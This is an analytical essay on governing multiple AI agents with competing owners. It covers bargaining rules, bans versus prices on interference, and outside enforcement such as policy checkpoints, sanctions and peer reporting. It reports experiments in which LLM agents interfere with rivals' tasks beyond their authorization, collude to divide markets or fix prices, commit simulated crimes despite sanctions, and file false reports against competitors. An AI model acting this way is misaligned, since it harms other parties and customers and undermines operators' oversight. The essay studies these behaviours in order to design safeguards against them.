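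Training can also fail on the first aim and succeed on the second. At a simulated road junction, all the algorithms that Skalse and colleagues tested collided about as often as a car driven at random but still increased their reward, which the paper describes as failing gracefully. In the layered design this would be a serious failure, because the agents would bargain successfully while still damaging each other's files. An action filter would serve as a backup safeguard.

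### Checking the whole plan

A checker that sees a complete plan can look for combinations of steps that are harmful together:

1. The agents negotiate a joint plan that sets out each agent's steps and the division of the money.
2. The checker runs the plan through a model of the server, following every result that could occur.
3. If any path leads to interference, the checker rejects the plan and names the step at fault, and the agents negotiate again.
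4. If no path does, the agents carry out the plan, and a monitor stops them if they depart from it.

On the server, the plan worth 10 passes, but the plan worth 12 fails at the step where A edits B's files. A plan in which A opens twenty sessions also fails, even though each request is harmless.

Yang and Yoshida check a small plan of this kind. Two agents that cannot see or communicate must reach their targets without colliding. Their observations never change, so no rule based on current observations can guide them, and the designers specify a sequence of three safe positions. A verification program confirms that the probability of a collision is zero.

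Adalat and colleagues go further by certifying many sets of obligations before learning begins. In their largest environments, a search considered up to 12,001 sets and certified up to 390. During training, the system tried the certified sets and favoured those with the best recent reward. It changed sets only between episodes, so the safety proof covered every episode. Like the layered design, their method puts safety first and payoff second, but their agents share one reward, so they have no payoff to divide.

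Agents that respond to what they find cannot write down every step in advance, so Sapien leaves gaps in its rules. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, the system writes the rules for those tasks only after the agent has fetched the list. A checker for joint plans could do the same, but it would then approve part of the plan during execution.

A plan check also doesn't restrict what the agents do if they fail to agree on a plan. If they can still threaten lockouts, the threats shift the split to (5, 5), even though every agreed plan is free of interference. The operator also needs an action filter to protect the disagreement point.

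### Maximising the Nash product

After the lower layer filters out actions that are not permitted, the agents need values for d₁ and d₂, their payoffs if they reach no agreement. They can get these values by running without an agreement under the same filter.

The product of the two gains is awkward for algorithms that learn a value for each action, because it multiplies two expected totals and is not itself a sum of rewards. Methods that improve a policy in small steps can work with its logarithm:

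> log(V₁ − d₁) + log(V₂ − d₂)

A small change to the policy that raises V₁ by δ₁ and V₂ by δ₂ changes this sum by about

> δ₁/(V₁ − d₁) + δ₂/(V₂ − d₂).

An extra unit of money therefore counts for more when it goes to the agent that has gained less. If the agents start from an equal split of (5, 5), A has gained 1 and B has gained 3. Moving a little money from B to A adds 1 per unit for A and subtracts ⅓ per unit for B, so the algorithm keeps moving money until both have gained 2, at (6, 4). Qiu and colleagues' method could use the same calculation for the aim it ranks below interference.

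### Agents that follow different bargaining rules

The choice of rule matters more when the companies cannot pay each other and must, for example, choose between two schedules for their joint work. Stastny and colleagues list the utilitarian rule, which maximises the total payoff, as a common option.

| | First schedule | Second schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs to A and B | 7.5, 2.5 | 5, 4 |
| Total (utilitarian rule) | **10** | 9 |
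| Product of gains (Nash rule) | 1.75 | **2** |
| Smaller gain (egalitarian rule) | 0.5 | **1** |

If A's company trained it on the utilitarian rule and B's company used the Nash rule, A would follow the first schedule and B the second. If neither schedule works unless both agents follow it, they end up with (4, 2), which is worse for both than either schedule.

Stastny and colleagues showed this kind of failure in 2021, in small games with learning algorithms that usually produce cooperation. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents typically cooperated. When there were several efficient outcomes and the agents preferred different ones, agents trained on the same rule did slightly worse together, and agents trained on different rules did much worse. In one game, some agents punished a partner for trying to follow a different fair rule, which they mistook for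 cheating.

To fix this, they gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. Before punishing a partner, an agent checked whether the partner was following a different rule and, if so, picked again from its own set. Coordination then failed only when the two sets had no rule in common.

However, a flexible agent can be exploited. If A accepts both the utilitarian and the Nash rule but B accepts only the Nash rule, they settle on the second schedule and A gets 5 instead of 7.5. Each company therefore has a reason to make its agent less flexible, which brings back the original failure. The experiments also assumed that agents knew each other's rewards, which competing companies may not want to reveal.

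### Limiting the loss when talks fail

Researchers have since tried to reduce the harm from failed talks without requiring agents to agree on what is fair. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes these as changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

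In one version, called renegotiation, an agent follows these instructions:

1. Choose a demand and a response to refusal, as before.
2. If the other agent does not use renegotiation, carry out that original strategy.
3. If it does, make the same demand, but propose a less harmful fallback if the demands clash.
4. If both agents propose the same fallback, accept it.

On the server, the agents could bargain as if a failure would lead to lockouts, and then work separately if the talks did fail. Suppose again that talks fail one time in five. The agents get (5, 5) when they succeed and (4, 2) when they fail:

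| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockouts possible | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Lockouts barred | 5.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Lockouts possible, with separate work as the fallback | 4.8 | 4.4 | 9.2 |

The fallback produces the same total as the ban, but both agents gain from it because it leaves their bargaining power unchanged. B would therefore accept the fallback but vote against the ban. The drawback is that both agents keep the ability to lock each other out, and will use it against anyone who does not take part.

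The calculation also assumes that the agents do not demand more once failure is less harmful. If talks began to fail more than one time in three, B would be worse off than without the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more.

Another version uses a surrogate goal. A's designer could make A care about something harmless, such as the reading on a counter, slightly more than it cares about being locked out. B would then have reason to threaten to change the reading instead, and if B carried out the threat, A's company would lose nothing of value. This works only if A gives in to the new threat as readily as it would have to the old one.

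Agents might still disagree about which fallback to use. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarise a result that limits how much they can lose from this. Under certain conditions, each agent has its own reason to adopt a strategy with a fallback, and if all of them do, each gets at least as much as in its least preferred efficient deal. With the two schedules, A's least preferred efficient deal is worth 5 to A and B's is worth 2.5 to B, so the guarantee is (5, 2.5) instead of (4, 2). Neither agent gains by holding out to trigger the fallback, because it would have got just as much by giving in completely.

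The guaranteed total of 7.5 is still well below the 9 or 10 that a deal would bring. The guarantee is also worthless when the companies can divide the 10 as they like, because the worst split A would accept gives it only the 4 it can earn alone.

The result depends on four conditions:

- the agents choose their commitments independently of each other;
- each can verify the other's commitment, for example by reading its source code;
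- each knows the other's payoffs and possible strategies;
- no agent expects the others to bargain harder against it because it has adopted the fallback.

Macé and colleagues believe that the third condition is easy to relax. The second would be a problem for competing companies, which have reasons to keep their agents' code private. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still investigating what happens when one agent commits before the other. Timing may matter because an agent that has irrevocably committed to a demand and a lockout can no longer adopt a fallback. The Center also wants to rework one of the published algorithms because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

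## The case for pricing interference instead of forbidding it

The ban on rewriting B's files leaves both companies worse off, with payoffs of (6, 4) instead of (7, 5). Advocates of pricing would avoid that loss by replacing the ban with a penalty for interference in the objective.

### Setting the price

If rewriting carries a penalty of p, the plan that includes it scores 12 − p and the plan without it scores 10, so agents that maximise the total choose rewriting when p is below 2. A hard constraint is equivalent to an unlimited penalty. The designer can fix p in advance or treat it as a Lagrange multiplier that a training algorithm adjusts.

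The payoffs already include whatever B loses when A changes B's files, so the penalty p should cover only harm that the payoffs leave out, such as harm to B's customers. If that harm is 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 still allows the rewriting, for a net gain of 1.5 over the ban. A harm of 3 would call for a penalty of 3, which is enough to prevent the rewriting.

A price on lockouts can also protect the disagreement point. If talks fail without a lockout, A's payoff exceeds B's by 2. B's threat works because a lockout would change that difference to −1. If B must pay A's full loss of 4, A is back at 4, B drops from 1 to −3, and the difference becomes 7, so the threat weakens B's position. Any payment above 1.5 makes B's threat useless, and any payment above 0.5 makes A's useless. Even if the operator underestimated the harm by half, the agents would still split the 10 as (6, 4). The argument from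 threats therefore supports a well-enforced price as much as a ban.

### Sen's theorem

The conflict between protecting people and giving them what they all want is not limited to servers. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of ranking outcomes can always identify a best one and also meet three conditions:

- it works whatever preferences people have;
- if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks that outcome higher (the weak Pareto principle);
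- at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes.

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom he calls Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it than see it go unread. Each has the final say over whether to read the book when the other does not. The contradiction follows in four steps:

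1. Prude prefers nobody reading to Prude reading, and has the final say, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd prefers Lewd reading to nobody reading, and has the final say, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
3. Both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".
4. The ranking now runs in a circle, and every outcome has another above it.

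Geist (2009) sets out the two remaining cases in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. In the first, both people have the final say over the same pair, and they may disagree about it. In the second, their pairs have no outcome in common. Suppose the first person decides between x and y and ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z from best to worst, while the second decides between z and w and ranks them y, z, w, x. Their rights put x above y and z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, so the ranking again runs in a circle, from x to y to z to w and back to x.

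On the server, the ban conflicts with a unanimous preference because B cannot consent to the rewriting. Sen's result is more troubling because the conflict arises even though Prude and Lewd are free to choose. Their conflict comes from preferences about what other people do, which Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) calls "meddlesome". Companies that compete for customers will usually have such preferences about each other.

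Saari and Petron (2019) interpret Sen's circles as a sign that people's choices are causing difficulties for others. One of their solutions gives a person the final say only when the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities", meaning serious harm to other people. This interpretation suits the pricing view, since a price is a standard way to make people take account of such harm. But pricing on this basis would also mean charging Lewd for Prude's disapproval.

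### What Nozick's answer leaves open

Nozick avoided the contradiction by having rights remove options instead of ranking them. Prude declines to read, which removes "Prude reads". Lewd chooses to read, which removes "nobody reads". Only "Lewd reads" is left. The social ranking no longer has to reflect anyone's rights, so the circle doesn't arise.

Both people would still prefer the excluded outcome in which Prude reads. The same problem arises in the example Nozick used in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which has four outcomes, w, x, y and z. The first person excludes y by choosing x over it, and the second excludes w by choosing z over it. The social ranking can then select only x or z, but everyone prefers w to x and y to z. Nozick's scheme therefore allows the kind of result for which he criticised a rival scheme.

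Sen replied in 1976 that a social ranking meant to take everything into account must include people's ability to exercise their rights. Ungureanu (2009), in *Paradoxul libertarian în cadrul informațional nozickian*, reports this reply and argues that Nozick's solution works only outside Sen's framework. Nozick's solution requires knowing who consented and how the present situation came about, whereas Sen's framework contains only preferences. A slave and a master may both prefer that the master not beat the slave to death, but their agreement does not make the slavery acceptable.

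Other theorists doubt that Sen's third condition describes rights correctly. Suzumura traces a series of accounts based on game theory to Nozick's remark. Geist summarises an example from these accounts in which two people each choose a white or a blue shirt. The first wants the shirts to match and the second wants them to differ. The first person's worst outcome is to wear white while the other wears blue, so the first chooses blue to rule that out, and the second chooses white. The first would have preferred both to wear white, and could have brought that about by changing shirts. By Sen's condition, this violates the first person's rights, even though that person chose freely.

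*Rights and Social Choice* (1987) goes further and denies that Sen's theorem shows any conflict between rights and the Pareto principle. But a better definition of rights does not help Prude and Lewd, who still end up with one outcome when both prefer another. They could avoid this if Prude gave up the right not to read, as Allan Gibbard's work on waivable rights suggests.

### Whether every principle beyond welfare makes everyone worse off

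*Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2004) defends a broader claim about methods that score states of the world. If a method's score depends on anything besides people's welfare, and also changes smoothly with the amount of some good, the method must sometimes prefer a state in which everyone is worse off.

For example, suppose two plans for the server both pay (6, 4), but in one of them A renames one of B's files, which doesn't affect anyone's welfare. A designer who objects to interference as such scores the plan without renaming higher. If the score changes smoothly with money, a small enough increase in the other plan's payoffs, say to (6.01, 4.01), won't close the gap. The designer still chooses (6, 4), although both companies would prefer the plan with renaming.

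The objection applies to a hard constraint even though the constraint does not change smoothly, because it rejects the rewriting plan however much both companies would gain. The objection also applies to some prices. If rewriting does no harm beyond what the payoffs include, a penalty of 3 makes both companies worse off, just as the ban does. Only a price equal to the actual loss of welfare avoids the objection.

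Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that a theory of fairness can contain several principles and give the Pareto principle priority, so that fairness matters only when people's preferences conflict. On the server, this theory would allow the move from (6, 4) to (7, 5). It could still forbid a rewriting that led to (8.5, 3.5), which has the same total of 12 but leaves B worse off. The ranking is not smooth, because a tiny gain for both companies can reverse it. Chang accepts this and argues that the smoothness condition rules out plausible moral theories.

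Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang later argued that the result also needs two strong assumptions, transitivity and independence. Kaplow and Shavell replied that this was irrelevant to their main point, because the critics concede that a society using a principle beyond welfare may still face a conflict.

Chang's reply preserves rights, but it reverses the order of the layered design by putting unanimous preference before non-interference. Someone who wants an unconditional ban on interference therefore cannot use it.

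### Property rules and liability rules

Lawyers face the same choice when they decide how to protect what people own. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) separates who holds an entitlement from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it if they pay a value that an outside body sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it.

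Suppose the companies have already agreed on (6, 4), and rewriting would add 2 after subtracting B's losses.

| Protection for B's files | What A needs in order to rewrite them | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Inalienability | Nothing is enough | 6, 4 |
| Property rule | B's agreement | 7, 5 |
| Liability rule | Payment of B's loss | 8, 4 |

The strict layered design makes B's protection inalienable. If B's company could waive it, the design would work like a property rule, and the companies could reach (7, 5) without an official price. The case for a liability rule is therefore strongest when consent is hard to get.

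Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with Guidacres, a tract of land divided among 1,000 owners. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would each pay $100, or $10 million in total, to turn it into a park, and the owners value it at $8 million. The sale could still fail if some owners hold out for more or some citizens pretend not to want the park. A public body that sets the price and collects the money avoids both problems. A server with 1,000 agents could need something similar if one useful change affected everyone's files.

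Drivers cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might accidentally injure, so the law makes them pay afterwards. A thief, however, knows who the victim will be and could have offered to buy the goods. By this reasoning, an operator might charge A for accidentally slowing B's jobs, but require A to ask before rewriting B's files.

Pricing also leaves open who should pay whom. In a dispute over pollution, a court could make the factory compensate its neighbours. Calabresi and Melamed add the less familiar option of letting the neighbours stop the pollution if they compensate the factory. On the server, B could likewise pay A to stop flooding the job queue. A designer has to assign the original entitlements whether they choose pricing or a ban.

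### A price on lost options

To set any of these prices, someone must first decide which acts count as interference. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had earlier developed a method that instead penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a wide range of goals, compared with doing nothing. In a game where most agents destroyed fragile patterns, an agent trained this way left them intact without anyone telling it to. In 2021 he proposed multi-principal attainable utility preservation, a version for one agent that serves several principals.

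In his example, one principal wants coffee and the other wants tea. The agent starts in a state that produces one unit of each per turn. It can move irreversibly to a state that produces two units of one drink and none of the other. Suppose the principals agree to weight coffee by θ and tea by 1 − θ. Specialising in coffee is then worth 2θ per turn, while staying put is worth 1. Unless the weights are exactly equal, the agent specialises and permanently loses the ability to make the other drink.

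Specialising the agent in coffee is a mistake if the principals may want to renegotiate. The tea principal might obtain a gem that is worth nothing to them but 1,000 to the coffee principal. The tea principal could trade the gem for control of the agent, but would have no reason to if the agent could no longer make tea.

Turner's proposal rewards the agent in each state for

> θu₁ + (1 − θ)u₂ + [q/(1 − q)] × [θV₁ + (1 − θ)V₂].

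Here u₁ and u₂ are what the coffee and tea principals receive now, and V₁ and V₂ are the most that each could still get if the agent later worked for that principal alone. The number q is the chance per turn that the agent receives new instructions. The agent also discounts later rewards by the chance that its instructions will have changed by then.

With θ = 0.6, q = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, each principal could still obtain 19 in the starting state, so the reward there is 1 + 19/9, or about 3.1. In the coffee state, the coffee principal could obtain 20 and the tea principal nothing, so the reward is 1.2 + 12/9, or about 2.5. The agent therefore stays in the starting state, which keeps both options open. It would specialise in coffee only if θ were above about 0.74, so a large enough gain can still outweigh the lost options.

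On the server, such a price would be higher for a permanent lockout than for an edit that B can undo from a backup. But Turner presented the formula as a first attempt and noted that it does not cover cases with several agents. A may remain able to make tea while stopping B from making any.

### Why defenders of the constraint distrust prices

Unlike a ban, a price depends on how accurately the designer estimates the harm. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1 for rewriting B's files. The table compares each policy's loss with what a designer who knew the true harm could achieve.

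| Harm not included in the payoffs | Loss from the ban | Loss from a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 28 |

The ban can never lose more than 2, the gain it gives up, but the loss from a price that is too low grows with the harm. Suppose the harm is 0.5 nine times in ten and 30 otherwise. A price that is too low then gives the better result nine times in ten but loses 2.8 on average, compared with 1.35 for the ban. A price of 3.45, the average harm, would stop the rewriting, but the designer would have to know how often the large harm occurs to set it.

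The right payment to the victim is also hard to estimate. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a landowner says his land is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or attached to the land. If the server's operator sets B's compensation 1.5 too low, the result is (9.5, 2.5) instead of (8, 4), and B is worse off than under the ban.

Even an accurate payment may be unfair. Nozick observes that full compensation returns the victim to where they started and leaves the whole gain to the person who crossed the boundary. This is why A gets 8 under the liability rule while B stays at 4. An official could try to estimate the price the two would have negotiated, but Nozick thinks the best way to find that price is to let them negotiate.

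He also argues that compensation does not cover the fear of people who are never harmed. Suppose someone tells you that they may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if they do. You would spend the month in fear, and so would everyone else under such a system, but only those with broken arms would be paid. Agents may not feel fear, but their companies would take precautions. If ten companies each spent 0.3 guarding against one rewriting, they would spend 3 in total, which is more than the gain of 2 from the rewriting.

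A price also deters interference only if the operator can detect it. If the operator catches one rewriting in four, a penalty of 3 reduces A's payoff by only 0.75 on average, and the penalty would have to exceed 8 to deter a gain of 2. A ban enforced by punishment would have the same weakness, but a filter that blocks the action beforehand does not depend on catching it afterwards. Turner has since warned against treating rewards as a specification of an agent's goals, so designers who apply a penalty of 3 during training may not get an agent that counts interference as a loss of 3.

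Finally, no finite price will deter an agent with enough at stake. Suppose the price of a lockout is 10, twice what B earns under even the better deal. If A wins a contract worth 50 that requires the whole server, it will accept the price and shut B out. If the price is only a penalty in A's objective, B receives nothing.

Many small gains can have the same effect. Chang discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that wants to remove a small minority. If only total satisfaction counts, the satisfaction of a large enough majority will always outweigh the minority's suffering. If 100 other agents on a server each gained 0.05 from shutting B out, their total gain of 5 would exceed B's loss of 4.

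Calabresi and Melamed themselves would not let a thief simply pay for what was stolen. They add an "undefinable kicker" to the penalty so that people cannot turn every property rule into a liability rule at will. They note that for bodily injuries, the law comes close to forbidding a sale altogether. Nozick similarly distinguishes a broken arm from a borrowed car, since few people would spend a month afraid of temporarily losing their car if they knew they would be fully compensated. Rewriting B's file is more like borrowing the car if B keeps good backups, but locking B out permanently is more like breaking its arm.

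## The case for rules enforced from outside the agents

A ban and a price both fail if agents ignore them. Training may not give an agent the limit its designer intended, and an agent may ignore a rule in its prompt that conflicts with its goal. Supporters of outside enforcement therefore want something other than the agent to enforce the rules, by withholding permissions, blocking actions or imposing sanctions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and places the enforcement layer entirely outside the agent.

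The argument is stronger when agents have different owners. A company can train and test its own agent, but it cannot see how another company trained its agent. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) concludes that no party can rely on safeguards that another party controls, and that rules belong at the point where one agent's action affects another. People who deal with strangers can fall back on courts and reputations, but Anthropic observes that agents do not yet have equivalents.

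### Permissions and checks before an action

The simplest outside rule is a permission. If the server does not let agent A write to agent B's folder, A cannot write there, however it was trained. In practice, permissions are usually broader. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, explains that companies grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, but assign work by task, which may change every hour. An agent responsible for one item in a queue can therefore often alter the others too.

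A policy enforcement point narrows this gap by checking each action against current rules just before it takes effect. It does the same job as an action filter inside a learner, but it belongs to the operator and covers every agent. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, describe one that works as follows:

1. An agent chooses an action, such as a click or a call to a tool.
2. The system holds the action back and converts it into a standard record of who is acting, on what, and with what content.
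3. It compares the record with explicit rules and with data it has seen earlier in the session.
4. A language model reviews difficult cases that the rules do not settle.
5. The system allows, rewrites, blocks or escalates the action, and logs the reason.

The history in step 3 lets the enforcement point catch harm that no single agent could see. For example, one agent might read payroll data, another might put the figures into a budget report, and a third might email the report to a customer. Each action looks ordinary by itself, but the enforcement point has a record of all three.

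In 300 test cases, the system blocked 95% of the actions it should have blocked, while rules written only into the agents' prompts blocked none. The system also blocked 8% of harmless actions. On a public benchmark of 1,220 actions, it caught 97% of the unsafe ones and wrongly intervened in 2% of the safe ones. A language model that judged every action by itself caught 99% but wrongly intervened in 11%. When Chen and colleagues ran the system on an Android emulator, it blocked only 82.5% of attacks.

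Kanchi tested enforcement between rival agents. Two agents running the same model each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and both needed a slot that only one could hold at a time. Either agent could lower the priority of the other's incident or remove it from the queue, though neither was authorized to. A schedule existed that let both finish on time.

Without enforcement, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. With DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 24 and 14. Kanchi then added a monitor that refused any action on another agent's incident. This stopped all interference by design, but both agents also finished in every run, compared with 16 of 40 for Sonnet 4.5 without the monitor, so in this case forbidding interference still left the agents a plan that worked for both.

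### A public record of states and penalties

Some harm appears only in a pattern of results. A firm may produce any amount it likes, so a checker has no individual decision to block, even if two firms are dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sanctions could prevent this.

In the simulated market, two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The more the firms made of a product, the lower its price. The set-up follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make a different product more cheaply. In that experiment, the firms soon took over one product each, although they could not communicate.

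Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned:** the prompt told each firm to maximise its long-run profit and set no rules about competition.
- **Constitutional:** the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms.
- **Institutional:** a public file listed the standings a firm could have (active, warned, fined or suspended), what would move it from one to another, and how it could recover.

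In the institutional regime, a program checked the market data each round for four signs of collusion: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. A second program could take only the steps listed in the public file, and recorded each one in a permanent log. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce for several rounds. Firms that corrected their behaviour earned credits towards smaller fines, and each firm could see its own standing and its rival's.

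The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and each of the others, which gave six pairings. With 15 runs per pairing, each regime had 90 runs. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded what two firms acting independently would produce.

| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
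|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institutional regime reduced the mean score in all six pairings. The prohibition in the prompt had no reliable effect. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

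The firms did not always comply with the public rules. The programs intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The fines, like a penalty for rewriting B's files, have to be large enough to make up for the violations that nobody detects. This favours rules based on public data, such as market shares, which firms cannot easily hide.

The experiment probably overstates what the fines achieved. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, the same two things the collusion score measures. The institutional notices also included instructions to diversify and the number of clean rounds firms still needed, neither of which was in the constitutional prompt. Running the experiment with this guidance but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that fall, so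 it does not show how much buyers gained.

### Sanctions that do not deter

Sanctions worked less well in a simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built to compare prevention with punishment. Ten agents, all running a Grok model, could work, vote and make proposals, but they could also steal, punch, intimidate and set fire to buildings. In one study, the researchers ran the town five times under each of four regimes. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes.

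| | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions if a report is upheld | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with a signed record to prove reports | 260 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked in advance | 0 | 0 |

Sanctions were associated with fewer crimes by the other agents, but not by Anchor. Anchor was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. In a later study, where victims could report crimes from anywhere in town, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

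Fines in the market experiment reduced the profit that firms were trying to maximise, while sanctions in the town experiment barely affected Anchor's goals. On the server, a fine may deter A if its task is to earn money, but if A's task is to finish one job whatever the penalty, the operator would do better to block the lockout.

Two of the three researchers had designed the protocol that blocked the crimes and kept the signed record. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses before the main runs and reported every run.

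### Reports from other agents

An operator with thousands of agents may not be able to check everything they do, so it might ask them to report one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what happens when some of the agents are dishonest. They simulated marketing agents competing for users' votes, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and they ran every setting with eight random seeds. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and agents removed by the operator earned nothing more.

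Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Some bad agents came from fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others had prompts that ranged from instructions to win at all costs to explicit instructions to misuse the reporting system.

In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned agents filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. When the operator removed every reported agent, it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these reports were also self-interested, because a rival that overfishes leaves less for everyone else.

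On the server, a false report could have the same effect as a lockout. If the operator removes any agent that the other reports, either agent can cut off the other's access by reporting it when talks fail. Both regain the threats that the ban removed, so the split returns to (5, 5).

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. The table shows how well each one separated bad agents from good ones, where a score of 1 is no better than chance. The first three columns are for fine-tuned bad agents, and the last shows the lowest score across all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

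| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Remove it only if a small model confirms the violation | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove the reporter if the model rejects the report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Check reports, weighted by the reporter's reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
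| Same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing failed reporters worked very well against agents whose prompts told them to abuse the system, because those agents filed so many false reports. It also removed honest agents that had made one mistake. The last method was first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It calculates an agent's reputation as

> (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

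where v is the number of its reports that the model confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers this to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. Because each false report costs more than the last, an agent cannot protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones at a steady rate.

The model checks an agent once the reputations behind the reports against it add up to 2/3. A single report from a new agent is enough. In the simulations, other agents could add their own reports. On a server with only two agents, B would have to report A twice to get a check if B had already made one mistaken report, and four times if it had made two, so help would come late if A really had locked B out.

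Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the checking model. They also divided agents into good and bad, but a company's agent might follow the rules until a valuable contract is at stake.

### Harm to people outside the bargain

Even perfect enforcement of non-interference would leave some victims unprotected, such as the buyers in Anthropic's pricing experiment, who bore the cost of the sellers' price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, including the private one, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

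The bargaining layer makes this worse, because it selects such deals whenever they are profitable. Suppose A and B sell similar services, and a price floor would raise their joint earnings from 10 to 13 but cost their customers 5. The floor violates no constraint between the agents. It raises the surplus over (4, 2) from 4 to 7, so the Nash rule gives (7.5, 5.5) instead of (6, 4). Both companies prefer this, although customers lose more than the companies gain.

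Customers cannot refuse the deal, because they are not a party to it. Protecting them from interference may not help, since a high price does not damage or take over anything they control. A ban on all harm to outsiders would go too far, because it would also forbid ordinary competition, such as A cutting its prices and taking customers from a third company. Outsiders therefore need rules against particular harms, such as a ban on price fixing.

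Such a rule must also cover sellers that never exchange a message. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a regulator that existed only in the agents' prompts reduced overpricing but did not end it. A regulator that changed the agents' actual payoffs did better. Under the prompt that had led to the higher prices, it cut a collusion index to 0.08, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. On the server, charging the companies for their customers' loss would cut the value of the price floor from 13 to 8, which is less than the 10 they can earn without it.

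As another remedy, Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* suggests including affected outsiders as players when designing the rules. The designer would then have to decide which outsiders count and what they are entitled to.

### Enforcers that make mistakes or cheat

An outside enforcer can choose the wrong rule. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider platforms that control which agents people may deploy. Using data on how different language models bargain, they calculate that limiting both sides to Gemini models would raise the combined payoff by about 11%. This works only if the platform also excludes one older Gemini model, because otherwise both sides might settle on that model and do worse than with no restriction.

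An enforcer can also take sides. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one of them host the system that applied the rules. An honest host prevented all crime, but a dishonest one let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of their false reports. The victims kept reporting crimes to the dishonest host, and no agent proposed removing any of its agents, although the rules allowed this.

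If A's company ran the server and ignored A's lockouts while blocking B's, only A could make a threat, and B would get 3.5. B would do better with no enforcement at all, in which case it would get 5.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues propose a shared record in which every action is a signed entry. Each organisation holds a copy and checks each entry against the rules itself, so no host can approve a forbidden action on everyone's behalf. The same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs with the shared record. However, the agents had no way to attack the protocol, and its rules cannot detect misleading messages.

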